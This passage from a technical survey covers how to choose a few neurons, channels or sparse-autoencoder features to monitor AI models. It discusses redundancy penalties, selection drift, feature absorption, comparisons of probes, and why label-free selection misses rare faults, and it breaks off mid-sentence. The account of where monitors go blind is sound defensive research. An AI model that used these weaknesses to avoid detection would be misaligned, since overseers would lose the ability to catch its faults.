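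The smaller student behaved this way. At a mismatch of about 0.1, its best pair came entirely from one teacher neuron, but its best set of four stayed balanced up to a mismatch of about 0.2. Once the method has selected a pair from one group, adding a neuron from the other group helps more than adding a third near-copy. The larger student is harder to explain, since pairs alone would account for only ten of the 15 neurons it needed.

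Mele and colleagues argue that the extra neurons are not simply a failure, because mapping entropy measures whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, not whether they do the same job. The number needed for balance therefore shows how much variability remains among the copies. This is a reasonable way to study a network, but the measure is coarse, since the smaller student needs four neurons whether its mismatch is 0.04 or 0.2. The extra neurons are still a drawback for a monitor that can read only a fixed number. If it could read only two neurons of the trained student, the method would leave it with no information about one of the teacher's two signals.

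Selecting neurons by determinant might avoid the problem. With every neuron rescaled to a variance of 1, the determinant score is about 0.004 for two near-copies with a mismatch of 0.04 and close to 1 for two neurons from different groups. The determinant criterion would therefore choose one representative of each teacher neuron in both the built and the trained student. But this test would not expose the main weakness of determinants, because the student contains no noise neurons.

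### A best set that changes during training

In a second experiment, Mele and colleagues trained a network with 30 hidden neurons on a task with no teacher. Each input was a ring of 50 numbers in which nearby values were similar, and this similarity extended further around the ring in one class of inputs than in the other. The network learned to tell the two classes apart after training on 15,000 examples.

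As the network trained, fifteen of its neurons became localised, meaning they responded to a small stretch of the ring. The other fifteen became oscillatory, with weights that alternated between positive and negative across the ring. Either group alone was enough to separate the two classes.

The researchers ran a fresh search at several points in training. At epoch 100 (after 100 passes through the examples), the best sets consisted almost entirely of localised neurons, whatever the budget. By epoch 1,000, this was still true of very small sets, but localised neurons made up less than half of a set of about seven and practically none of a set of ten or more. The mapping entropies for a budget of 15, where a set can hold one whole group, show the reversal:

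| Epoch | All 15 localised neurons | All 15 oscillatory neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| 200 | about 0.32 | about 0.32 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.31–0.33 |

Lower is better. The oscillatory group's score hardly changed, and it took the lead because the localised group's score became worse.

To find out whether the search itself had caused the switch, Mele and colleagues estimated how many sets of 15 had each possible score. The best-scoring sets came entirely or mostly from one group, and mixed sets generally scored worse. At epoch 300 there were two separate regions of good scores, and some runs of the search ended in one and some in the other. Two builders who ran the same method on the same network could therefore have selected almost entirely different neurons.

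A selection can go out of date as training continues. A builder who chose 15 neurons at epoch 100 would have mostly localised ones, but by epoch 1,000 the method would recommend non-localised ones instead. Checking for this takes little work, because rescoring the existing set on new recordings takes one evaluation, whereas finding a new set requires another search.

A worse score doesn't prove that the old set has stopped working. The localised neurons could still separate the classes after training, and Mele and colleagues didn't test an early selection on a later version of the network. The change also happened early in a training process that ran for up to 30,000 epochs, so the experiment doesn't show how much worse a set of channels would perform after a developer briefly retrains a finished model.

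Rankings also change during training in larger networks. In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) followed the channels of ResNet-18, an image network, through 200 epochs of training. They scored each channel's "input capture", which within one layer ranks channels by their variance before later processing steps rescale them. At epoch 50, this ranking had a correlation of 0.60 with its final order, compared with 0.27 for a ranking by relevance to the task, which requires labels. The label-free ranking therefore settled earlier, but it still changed considerably after the first quarter of training.

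### Accuracy against random subsets

Mele and colleagues also tested whether the network could classify accurately with only the selected neurons. They removed all the other hidden neurons from the 30-neuron classifier and compared its accuracy with that of networks that kept random sets of the same size.

With 8 or 12 neurons, the selected set beat the typical random set at every stage of training tested. The gap was smaller at 15 and 18 neurons and had almost disappeared at 22. This is expected, because any two sets of 22 neurons chosen from the same 30 share at least 14.

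Before measuring accuracy, the researchers readjusted the output bias, the constant that sets the boundary between the two classes. Without this step, every reduced network would have scored close to 50%, because removing neurons shifts the output and puts nearly every input in one class. In a monitor, the same shift would put the alarm threshold in the wrong place, and a builder without labels would need another way to set it.

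The second test used MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, shifted by random amounts to make the task harder. The network again had 30 hidden neurons. With only two neurons, every reduced network did poorly. From about 3 to 12 neurons, the selected set usually performed much better than most random sets and was often close to the best of them. With larger sets, the difference shrank until it was within the spread of the random results.

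Mele and colleagues compared mapping entropy only with random subsets. They left supervised pruning scores to future work because those scores use information that mapping entropy is designed not to use. That reason doesn't apply to variance, entropy or determinants, which are also computed from activations alone. The experiments therefore show that mapping entropy beats random selection in small networks at small budgets, but they don't show whether it beats simpler label-free scores.

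Pruning also differs from monitoring because a pruned network needs neurons that together produce the right output, whereas a monitor needs neurons that respond when something goes wrong, even if the output looks normal. Mele and colleagues tested only pruning, in networks with a single hidden layer. They say their method doesn't find the best reduced network in any absolute sense, and they propose trying it on wider and deeper networks and on transformers.

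### Variance and relevance drift apart

Measurements by Safaai and colleagues allow a partial check of the assumption that channels which vary a lot are also relevant. The team trained five copies each of three larger image networks (ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2) on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and recorded every channel on the same 5,000 images.

Relevance here means the information a channel gives about the network's margin, which is its score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. This information is estimated from a correlation, using the Gaussian formula. In networks with random weights, channels with high input capture also tended to be relevant, with a rank correlation of 0.71 in ResNet-18 and 0.72 in VGG-16. After ten epochs of training, the correlations had fallen to 0.39 and 0.05. Across all layers of the finished networks,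 the average was 0.012.

So a rule that works on a network with random weights can fail on the same network after training. Safaai and colleagues explain this with a simplified linear channel, Y = w·X + noise. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs and c their covariance with the margin. Input capture then rises fastest when the weights w change in the direction

Σw

while relevance rises fastest in a direction proportional to

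c − m Σw

where m is a number that depends on the channel. The subtraction removes some of the movement that would only make the channel vary more. Unless c happens to line up with the strongest variation in the inputs, the two directions can be almost unrelated. In ResNet-18 they stayed close to perpendicular throughout training. The calculation shows how variance and relevance can separate, not that training pursues either of them.

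The relevance measure is a weak point in this evidence. Estimating relevance with a method that doesn't assume Gaussian data gave channel rankings whose average correlations with the original ones were only 0.02 to 0.10, so some of the apparent separation could be error in estimating relevance. However, replacing the margin with five other targets, including the loss and the class label, never raised the average correlation with input capture above 0.10. None of these targets resembles a hidden fault, which might be more or less visible in high-variance channels than the network's ordinary task is.

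In a pilot on a vision transformer, a type of network closer to language models, the correlation averaged 0.01. But it ranged from −0.23 to 0.38 in individual layers, and the images came from a dataset the model had not been trained on.

### Equal relevance, unequal redundancy

Two channels can be equally relevant even if the rest of the layer can replace only one of them. Suppose the target is T = u + v, where u and v are independent Gaussian signals with variance 1. Two channels carry identical copies of u, and a third carries v. Each channel alone provides half a bit of information about T. A monitor can drop one copy of u without losing any information, but if it drops the third channel, it loses all its information about v.

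Even a score called "redundancy" can fail to measure the overlap between channels. One common definition in partial information decomposition sets the redundancy of two channels about a target equal to the smaller of their individual relevances. In the example, this gives half a bit both for the two copies and for u and v, which have nothing in common. In the trained networks, Safaai and colleagues found that redundancy scores of this kind correlated at 0.99 with relevance and only about 0.05 with the actual overlap between channels.

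To measure whether other channels could take over, they removed 2,720 channels one at a time, without retraining, and recorded how much the network's loss (its training error score) rose. They then replaced each channel with a weighted mixture of the eight channels in the same layer that best predicted it. They call this help from other channels peer support.

Among channels whose removal raised the loss by more than 0.001, the imitation reduced the damage in 84% of cases and undid a median of 69% of it. Peer support also varied between equally relevant channels. Among channels with similar relevance, the accuracy of the imitation predicted how much damage it would undo, with a correlation of 0.22. Neither relevance nor input capture predicted this in the same comparison.

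A correlation of 0.22 is modest, so peer support explains only a small part of what happens when a channel disappears. Peer support also doesn't always let a monitor read fewer channels, since replacing one channel with a mixture of eight frees a place in the budget only if the monitor already reads those eight for other reasons.

### Redundancy spread over many channels

Safaai and colleagues also counted how many other channels they needed to predict a given channel 95% as well as all the candidate peers could together, up to a limit of ten. In the earliest layers, one was enough for 28–48% of channels. In the deepest layers, 67–78% of channels reached the limit.

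A pairwise penalty can detect that one channel repeats another, but it may miss that a channel repeats a combination of several others, and the error grows with the number of channels in the combination. A penalty that averages the overlaps deducted half a bit for the earlier channel that was the sum of two signals. For a sum of ten independent signals of equal variance, each already read in its own channel, it deducts only 0.08 bits, even though the sum adds nothing new.

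Training spreads redundancy across more channels. In ten runs of ResNet-18, the average number of channels needed rose from 3.1 with random weights to 4.3 after 100 epochs, and the share that reached the limit rose from 7% to 20%. Tests that use exact or near-exact copies therefore represent early layers better than late ones, and a method that passes them may do worse deeper in a network.

An older approach measures redundancy for a whole layer. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, split a layer's activity into uncorrelated components, ordered them by variance and fitted a power law, in which the variance of the i-th component is proportional to i^α. When α is more negative, the variances fall faster, so fewer components account for most of the layer's activity and the layer is more redundant.

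Marshall and Kirchner found that variance fell most steeply from one component to the next in the early and late layers of an image network, and most slowly in the middle layers. In the language model GPT‑2 XL, α stayed above −1 at every depth, which indicates comparatively little redundancy. This matters when only a few neurons can be monitored, because no set of ten neurons can linearly reconstruct a larger share of a layer's variance than its ten largest components hold. If a layer of 6,400 neurons followed the power law exactly, those ten components would hold 31% of the total variance with α = −1, but only 9% with α = −0.7. These percentages are only illustrations, because Marshall and Kirchner fitted the law to components 10 to 50 and found clear departures from it in the later layers of their image network.

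The spectrum of variances can't show which neurons to keep, or even whether a layer contains duplicates. Two identical neurons, each with a variance of 1, produce components with variances of 2 and 0, and so does one neuron with a variance of 2 beside another that never changes. Safaai and colleagues' later counts are more useful for selection because they keep the identity of each channel.

Developers can change how much redundancy a model has by changing how they train it. Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, generally made the spectrum steeper. Safaai and colleagues instead reduced redundancy by penalizing overlap while training ResNet-18. In a single run, the average overlap between channels fell by 67% while accuracy stayed at about 77%. Two models that do a task equally well can differ greatly in redundancy, so a builder can't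 assume that a penalty tuned on one will suit the other.

### Redundancy penalties on trained channels

Safaai and colleagues tried one score that closely resembles entropy minus a pairwise penalty:

input capture − β × average overlap

The overlap here is the average information a channel shares with every other channel in its layer, not just with those already chosen. Two exact copies therefore receive the same penalty, and selecting one doesn't lower the other's score. The score was used for pruning, with the same share of channels removed from each layer. A small overlap penalty helped slightly on ResNet-18 and VGG-16, but another score or combination of scores did better on all three networks.

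Their wider pruning comparison includes random selection, and the results show that a sensible-sounding score is not necessarily reliable. The numbers below summarise how much accuracy each network kept as the researchers removed more of its computation, retraining it briefly after each cut. Higher numbers are better.

| How channels were chosen | ResNet-18 | VGG-16 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
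| At random | 0.614 | 0.523 | 0.285 |
| Largest activations | 0.243 | 0.140 | 0.320 |
| Largest weights | 0.393 | 0.563 | 0.313 |
| Best relevance-based method | 0.606 | 0.448 | 0.346 |
| Best method based on input capture and overlap | 0.669 | 0.483 | 0.420 |

One of the simplest label-free rules, keeping the channels with the largest activations, did far worse than random selection on two of the three networks. On VGG-16, random selection also beat the best method from each information-based group. Methods based on input capture and overlap always beat those based on relevance, which supports the researchers' main claim that relevance is a poor guide to which channels a network can do without.

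These results only partly apply to monitoring. The comparison ranked the channels of all layers together, so if a score ran lower in one layer than in the others, pruning by that score could remove nearly all of the layer and badly damage the network. Random pruning avoids this because it spreads the cuts evenly across layers. A monitor can skip a whole layer without changing the network, so the same score might do much less harm when used for monitoring.

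### The comparison that is still missing

As of November 2026, no published study appears to have applied a label-free criterion with a redundancy penalty to both fixed and learned channels and then used the selected channels for monitoring. Mele and colleagues come closest to applying such a criterion to both kinds of channel, but theirs has no explicit redundancy penalty. Safaai and colleagues use a redundancy penalty but apply it only to channels from real networks.

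*Mutual Information Preserving Neural Network Pruning* (2024) considers whether selection can work before training. It argues that the activations of a sufficiently expressive network should contain all the information in the input, even if the network is untrained. Its method removes redundant neurons while preserving the information shared between neighbouring layers, and can run before or after training. The argument concerns the total information in a layer, but a small monitor depends more on which channels hold the relevant information. The drift in ResNet-18's rankings suggests that training considerably changes which channels those are.

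The closest work on monitoring is *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026), which detects the topics of text from 150 SAE features per layer in two small language models. One of the selection rules it tries keeps the features with the largest total activation. This rule needs no labels, but it doesn't penalize choosing several features that respond to the same thing.

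## Selecting sparse autoencoder features in language models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which represents a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, can produce tens of thousands of features to monitor in every layer. Researchers have used SAE features to track the topics of a model's text. On a small model, a label-free rule that kept fewer than 1% of the features performed almost as well as rules that used labels, but it performed much worse than them on a larger model. Duplicate features are also harder to recognise than duplicate neurons, because two features can represent the same concept without ever being active at the same time.

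### Thousands of mostly silent channels

The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained on GPT‑4o has about 512,000 features, but only 64 are active on a typical token. The average feature therefore fires on one token in 8,000 and has an entropy of about 0.002 bits. In a recording of a million tokens, it fires about 125 times. Two independent features that each fire at this rate would fire together about once in 64 million tokens. If a pair never fires together in the recording, an analyst therefore can't tell whether the two are unrelated or mutually exclusive.

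Individual features can be far from this average. Dead features, which never fire, have zero variance and zero entropy, so most label-free scores rank them last, but they have to be removed before applying a rule that divides each channel by its standard deviation. At the other extreme, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues report in a March 2025 Google DeepMind research update that two common types of SAE contain features that fire on a large share of tokens and often have no clear meaning. An entropy ranking would place these features at the top.

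Each SAE also fits only one layer. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) notes that an SAE's features depend on the activations it learned from, so Google's public collection, Gemma Scope, has 34 separate SAEs for Gemma 3 4B. The residual stream carries information from layer to layer, so the same concept can appear in many of these SAEs under different feature numbers.

### One concept in several features

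In feature splitting, a larger SAE uses several narrow features for a concept that a smaller SAE covers with one. For example, it may have separate features for algebra and geometry instead of one for mathematics. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an example in Gemma 2 2B, where one feature fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another on tokens starting with a capital "L". A monitor for that letter has to read both. Splitting leaves room to monitor fewer other concepts, but it is manageable because each feature does what its description suggests.

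Absorption is more troublesome because a feature fails to fire on some of the cases it appears to cover. In one Gemma SAE, a feature for tokens starting with "s" has an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases that the monitor catches, and a perfect score is 1. But this feature does not fire on the word "short". Instead, a feature for "short" fires, and its direction includes a component for starting with "s". Switching off the "short" feature badly damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter, but it had little effect after the researchers removed the "s" component from the feature.

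The sparsity penalty causes absorption. Suppose concept A is present in 25% of inputs and concept B in 5%, and B never occurs without A. With one feature per concept, both features must fire whenever B is present. The SAE can use one feature instead of two by adding A's direction to B's feature and silencing A's feature on those inputs. The reconstruction is still perfect. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, the total activation on such an input falls from 2 to 1.41, so the penalty is smaller. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE on artificial data with this structure and got this solution, but when the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones.

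In this example, A's feature does not fire on a fifth of the inputs that contain A. A pairwise penalty is also less likely to detect that the two features are related. Features that followed A and B exactly would share 0.11 bits of information, but the SAE's learned features never fire together and share only 0.02 bits.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes another pattern, feature sharding, in which several features contribute nearly the same direction to the rebuilt activation but fire in different contexts. An SAE might, for example, have no general feature for colour, only one for colour in gendered language and others for colour in particular grammatical roles. In Pythia‑160M, a small research model, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". On the same test text, they fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. Yet adding either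 feature's direction to the model's activations had much the same effect, raising the score of "aim" as the next word by an average of 0.56 or 0.61 across 18 prompts.

### Similar directions and shared firing

Zhang and Wang's study, from October 2026, starts from the idea that SAE features should be "atomic interpretable units": each feature should stand for one concept, and each concept should have only one feature. They measure redundancy by the cosine similarity between two features' decoder directions:

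sim(i, j) = dᵢ·dⱼ / (‖dᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

Here dᵢ is the direction that feature i contributes when the SAE rebuilds an activation. They call a pair redundant if the similarity is at least 0.7.

Each feature also has encoder weights, which determine when it fires. Zhang and Wang don't use these to measure redundancy, because training already discourages duplicate encoders. Two features with the same encoder always fire together, so merging them reduces the sparsity penalty. The usual training objective doesn't stop features with different encoders from sharing a decoder direction.

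The researchers ranked the features in each of more than 600 SAEs by dominance, a feature's average share of total activation. In the median SAE, features in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many redundant partners as the average active feature. Dominant features were also slightly harder to explain. In one test, a language model was given a feature's explanation and had to rank three text examples by how strongly the feature fired on each. It got the order right 61.8% of the time for the dominant quarter and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 16.7% for random guessing.

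This is a reason for caution about the simplest label-free rule, which keeps the features with the largest total activation, because that rule tends to select much the same features. But the gap in explanations is small, and on three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, the gap appeared in no more than half of the sparse autoencoders. The redundancy result comes from models with at most 2.7 billion parameters.

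Two features with similar directions don't necessarily waste a place in the monitor's budget. Zhang and Wang also checked how often such pairs fire together, and compared them with pairs that fire about as often but have dissimilar directions (a similarity below 0.3):

| How the two features fire | Similar directions | Dissimilar directions |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly together | 27.4% | 2.1% |
| One mostly within the other | 16.1% | 1.2% |
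| Almost never together | 21.6% | 80.0% |
| Partly together | 34.9% | 16.7% |

In only about a quarter of the pairs with similar directions, reading one feature shows when the other fires, which is the kind of duplication that matters most for monitoring. In about a fifth of the pairs, the features almost never fire together. A penalty based on decoder similarity would discard one feature from such a pair, while a penalty based on shared firing would keep both. Keeping both is better for detection, because a feature that fires on "the" does not detect possessives. Decoder similarity is more useful after an alarm, for showing that two features may concern the same thing.

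Decoder similarity is more practical to calculate because it requires only the SAE's weights, not recorded activations. Shared firing depends on the recorded text and is hard to estimate for features that rarely fire. Zhang and Wang included a pair of features only if each had fired at least 20 times.

It isn't clear how common sharding is. Two features firing separately is weak evidence of it, because 80% of the pairs with dissimilar directions also fire separately. The researchers therefore gave GPT‑5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, examples of the text on which each feature fired, without saying which pairs had similar directions. It consistently judged the two features to be varieties of one broader concept in 13.3% of the similar pairs and 3.3% of the dissimilar ones. For more than half of the pairs in each group, it found too little evidence to decide.

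### Monitoring topics with 1,500 features

*Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, from November 2026, compares label-free and labelled selection on a real monitoring task. The monitor must identify the topic of each token as Gemma 3 writes a reply. This could help an operator notice, for example, that a billing assistant has begun giving legal advice. The researchers had GPT‑5.6 Luna write 10,000 artificial conversations about seven business topics, including law, finance and healthcare, with a topic label for each passage. They used 7,000 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing.

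They ran the conversations through two versions of Gemma 3, with about 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, and recorded SAE features from the last ten layers. Each layer's SAE has 16,384 features. The monitor keeps 150 per layer, or 1,500 of the 163,840 in total, chosen by one of four rules:

- **Summation** uses no labels. It keeps the features with the largest total activation over the training text.
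- **Dynamic selection** also uses no labels. For each token, it keeps the 150 features that are strongest on that token in each layer.
- **The F-statistic** uses topic labels. It keeps the features whose average activation differs most between topics, relative to how much it varies within a topic.
- **Group lasso** also uses topic labels. It fits one probe to all of a layer's features, with a penalty that pushes many of their weights to zero.

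A fifth version skips the SAE and reads all the raw hidden states of the ten layers. The researchers trained three kinds of detector on each input: a GRU, which carries a running memory from token to token; a convolutional network, which looks at the latest 379 tokens; and a small transformer. The table gives macro-F1, the F1 score averaged over the seven topics, as a percentage:

| Input | 1B, GRU | 1B, convolutional | 1B, transformer | 4B, GRU | 4B, convolutional | 4B, transformer |
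|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 94.5 | 96.2 | 94.3 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 91.8 |
| Dynamic | 96.1 | 97.3 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 97.1 | 94.0 |
| F-statistic | 96.4 | 96.2 | 95.7 | 96.4 | 95.5 | 95.0 |
| Group lasso | 96.8 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 96.3 | 95.5 | 94.9 |
| Raw hidden states | 96.5 | 96.7 | 95.9 | 96.3 | 97.5 | 94.9 |

On the 1B model, using labels to choose the features added at most 2.3 points to the summation score. On the 4B model, it added about 3 points for two of the detectors and 9 for the GRU.

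These scores come from finished text that the model only had to read, a stage called prefill. The harder test was decode, in which Gemma writes its own replies. A model computes a token's hidden state in the same way in both stages, so the researchers could use the detectors without retraining. The new replies had no labels for each token, so the researchers measured purity, the percentage of tokens that the detector assigned to a topic that the user had asked about:

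| Input | 1B, GRU | 1B, convolutional | 1B, transformer | 4B, GRU | 4B, convolutional | 4B, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 91.1 | 89.9 | 94.5 | 69.4 | 75.8 | 90.2 |
| Dynamic | 94.5 | 94.4 | 94.1 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.2 |
| F-statistic | 93.2 | 92.2 | 96.5 | 95.3 | 90.4 | 96.3 |
| Group lasso | 96.6 | 93.8 | 97.7 | 96.7 | 92.5 | 94.0 |
| Raw hidden states | 95.8 | 95.1 | 94.7 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 88.3 |

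Summation again did worst on the 4B model, and by a wider margin. The researchers also measured the share of replies in which every requested topic received at least a tenth of the tokens. For the 4B convolutional detector, this share was 34% with summation and 81% with the F-statistic. Even good detectors scored well below 100% on this measure, mostly because Gemma left out some topics when a prompt asked for several.

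Dynamic selection seems to show that a label-free rule can perform about as well as labelled ones, but it doesn't meet a budget of 150 channels per layer because it has to compute all 16,384 features in each layer to find the strongest on the current token. Its detectors also need a separate input for each of about 54,000 features, so their GRU has 42.5 million parameters, compared with 2.1 million when the features are fixed in advance.

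None of the four rules explicitly penalises redundancy. Group lasso comes closest, because it fits the features together and can give zero weight to one that adds nothing to the others. Yet its macro-F1 scores were always within 0.4 points of the F-statistic's. With 1,500 features for seven topics, duplicates may have done little harm.

Another test suggests that many of the selected features were redundant. The researchers set the features to zero one layer at a time and measured how far the detector's predicted topics overlapped with the correct ones. For the 4B GRU with the F-statistic, removing any single layer lowered the overlap by at most 1.2 points, and the ten separate losses added up to only 4.2 points. The other nine layers could therefore almost entirely replace any one layer's 150 features. With summation, removing layer 29 alone lowered the overlap by 32.5 points. A rule that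 checked for redundancy between layers might need far fewer than 1,500 features, but the study didn't try using fewer.

All the detectors learned from labelled text, including those that used summation or dynamic selection, so labels were already available for the F-statistic, which needs just one extra pass through the data. The task also favoured label-free selection. The seven topics were equally common and made up nearly all of the text, so highly active features had a good chance of being informative about them. That would be much less likely for a rare fault. The study has no baseline of randomly chosen SAE features, so we can't tell how much of summation's 94–96% on the 1B model came from the selection rule. The listed settings include only one random seed, so differences of a few tenths of a point are weak evidence.

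Detectors reading the raw hidden states were about as accurate as those reading the best SAE inputs. Detectors reading a fixed set of SAE features were smaller, with 1.4 to 3.6 million parameters, against 7.6 to 20.7 million for those reading the 4B model's raw states. But the raw-state detectors read all 25,600 coordinates. The researchers didn't try selecting 1,500 of them, which would have shown whether the smaller size came from the SAE or just from reading fewer inputs.

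### Energy first, labels second

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features related to the sentiment of film reviews in an SAE with 32,768 features from one layer of Pythia‑70M. He used labels only after narrowing these to the 512 features with the highest "energy", their average absolute activation over 4,096 sentences. Since SAE activations are never negative, this first step ranks features by mean activation, which is almost the same as the summation rule in the topic study.

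The labelled step tests which of the 512 are related to sentiment. With so many candidates, some will match the labels by chance. Enkhbayar deals with this by giving every feature a knockoff, a random decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but is generated without looking at the labels. He then trains one classifier on the features and their decoys together and compares the weights:

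Wⱼ = |βⱼ| − |β̃ⱼ|

βⱼ is the weight of the real feature and β̃ⱼ that of its decoy. If a feature has no connection with sentiment, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. The method picks the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

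The threshold was 0.158, and 129 features passed. The inequality holds only if no more than 11 features had a W of −0.158 or below. Under the method's assumptions, at most 10% of the selected features are false discoveries on average.

One of those assumptions is that the decoys match the features' joint distribution. Enkhbayar generates them from a Gaussian distribution, which SAE features don't follow, so the 10% guarantee is only approximate here. He interprets the other 383 features as noise or spurious correlations, but some could be real features unrelated to sentiment, such as one for place names.

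The energy step has no such guarantee, and it discards 98% of the dictionary before any labels are used. Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important features. One of the strongest features in his final set fires on only 5% of inputs, which he treats as a reason not to filter by activity. He didn't test any of the low-energy features, so we can't tell from his results whether selecting by energy was better than choosing 512 features at random.

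Redundant features that remain after the energy step also weaken the labelled test. The decoys have to match the correlations among the real features, which limits how much each decoy can differ from its original. The limit depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is close to zero when some features are near-duplicates. Enkhbayar's construction uses the same limit for all 512 features, so one pair of near-duplicates can make every decoy hard to tell apart from its original. Removing near-duplicates before the test requires no labels and could make the test more sensitive.

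### SAE features against plain probes

Researchers disagree about whether SAE features are better for monitoring than an ordinary probe on the raw activations. In an April 2025 study of GPT‑4o, Tillman and Mossing found that SAE features had some advantages. The four tasks were detecting harassment, detecting violence, detecting wrong answers to factual questions, and telling positive film reviews from negative ones. For their main SAE probe, they took each feature's highest value in a passage, used labels to keep the 1,000 features whose averages differed most between the two classes, and trained a classifier on those features. The ordinary probe used the raw activations at the last token.

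The SAE probe generally did better than the plain probe. The main exception was sentiment, where it did worse when training examples were scarce. It also generalised worse than the plain probe in two of four tests where new passages differed in language or format from the training data. A third method, prompted probing, needed the fewest examples but takes extra computation, because it adds a question such as "Does the passage contain violence?" and reads the activations at the end.

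Using around 1,000 features worked best, but for harassment, with all the training data, just 10 of the 512,000 gave competitive results. That is encouraging for a monitor that can track only a few features, although choosing those 10 required labels. Tillman and Mossing also tried finding a direction without labels. They asked the model about the category, took the differences between its activations for pairs of passages, and used the main direction in which these differences varied. They needed labels only to decide which end of the direction counted as positive. This method never beat asking the model for an answer, and both approaches require someone to name the problem first.

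Smith and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. They trained probes on 4,046 examples to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, including jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that the probes had not seen. They measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one. The plain probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the final test.

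A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, again chosen with labels, SAE probes fitted it well and worked on similar requests, but they did clearly worse on the final test. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed about half the gap. The SAE probes did worse partly because the SAE had lost information. A plain probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when the requests were similar to the training data, and 0.048 lower on the final test. After these and other negative results, the Google DeepMind team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority.

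Differences in tasks and baselines explain some of the disagreement. In the harmful-intent task, Gemma seems to gather the relevant information at the token that ends the user's message, so taking the highest value over the whole prompt helped little, whereas it helped the OpenAI probe a lot. Smith and colleagues also cite a broad study by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, in which SAE probes rarely won. Taking the highest value over a passage could help SAE probes beat probes that read one token, but SAE probes had no consistent advantage over attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. Tillman and Mossing didn't test attention probes, so their comparison may overstate the SAE's relative performance.

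Defenders of SAEs reply that these are the wrong tasks. Zhang and Wang describe an argument by Kenny Peng and colleagues that SAEs do worse on concepts researchers name in advance but are good at revealing concepts nobody thought to look for. In a small example from Smith and colleagues' work, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data before training any of the probes, which they acknowledge also helped the plain probe. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in data without an SAE, by looking at the text that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

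*Train on prefill, monitor at decode* cites a deployment at the Japanese company Rakuten in which SAE probes trained on artificial examples detected personal data in real traffic better than other probes. It also cites Goodfire's September 2026 advice against using an SAE when the target concept is already known. In the study itself, the topics were known in advance, and raw hidden states did about as well as SAE features.

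More recent comparisons still use labels to rank features, so they don't show whether a builder without labels could find the useful ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares plain, attention and SAE probes, and picks SAE features by how much their average activation differs between positive and negative examples. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) ranks channels the same way on 113 tasks. It argues that many features of transcoders, sparse networks that imitate part of a model's computation, are really just neurons. *The Signs Were Always There* compares an SAE with an untrained dictionary built from the signs of raw coordinates, but also ranks features by how they differ between classes. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) selects 20 features by the information they share with the class label. It also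 tests 20 randomly chosen active features, a baseline that the topic-monitoring study lacks.

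## What selection without labels can miss, and how to test a chosen set

The main objection to label-free selection is that activation statistics measure how a channel's activity varies, which may have little to do with whether the channel is useful for monitoring. The problem is worst for rare faults, because a channel that responds only to a rare fault is silent on nearly every input and so has almost no entropy. A builder can rank such channels higher, but the statistics can't be used to tell which of them are useful. The builder therefore still needs some labelled events at the end to find out whether the chosen channels detect anything.

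### A fault on one input in 10,000

Suppose a channel is on exactly when a model does something dangerous, which happens on one input in 10,000. No detector could be better, yet the channel's entropy is only

−0.0001 log₂ 0.0001 − 0.9999 log₂ 0.9999 ≈ 0.0015 bits

A binary channel that is on for 1 input in 10,000 has about 0.0015 bits of entropy. A channel that follows a fair coin has 1 bit, about 680 times as much. The gap in variance is even larger, at about 0.0001 against 0.25.

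A redundancy penalty doesn't stop other channels from outscoring the rare, perfect detector. Suppose the monitor has already chosen one fair-coin channel, and a second disagrees with it on only one input in 5,000. After subtracting all the information the two share, the second channel still scores 0.0027 bits. That is more than the perfect detector scores, and an independent noise channel scores far higher still.

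Labels remove this difficulty because each channel can be scored by how much information it carries about the fault. The fault has an entropy of 0.0015 bits, so no channel can score higher than that. The perfect detector reaches this limit, and an unrelated coin flip scores 0. The rare channel does badly only when it is scored against variation unrelated to the fault.

The recording may also be too short to capture a rare channel's activity. A channel that turns on for an average of one in 10,000 inputs has a 37% chance of never turning on in 10,000 independent inputs, and then no statistic computed from the recording can distinguish it from a dead channel.

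Measurements on a real language model are consistent with this. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, looked for signs of prediction errors that a model's own confidence doesn't reveal. On GPT‑2 with 124 million parameters, a trained linear probe had a correlation of 0.28 with the size of the error, after controlling for confidence and overall activation size. Four ready-made statistics of the same activations, including their entropy, had correlations between −0.11 and 0.

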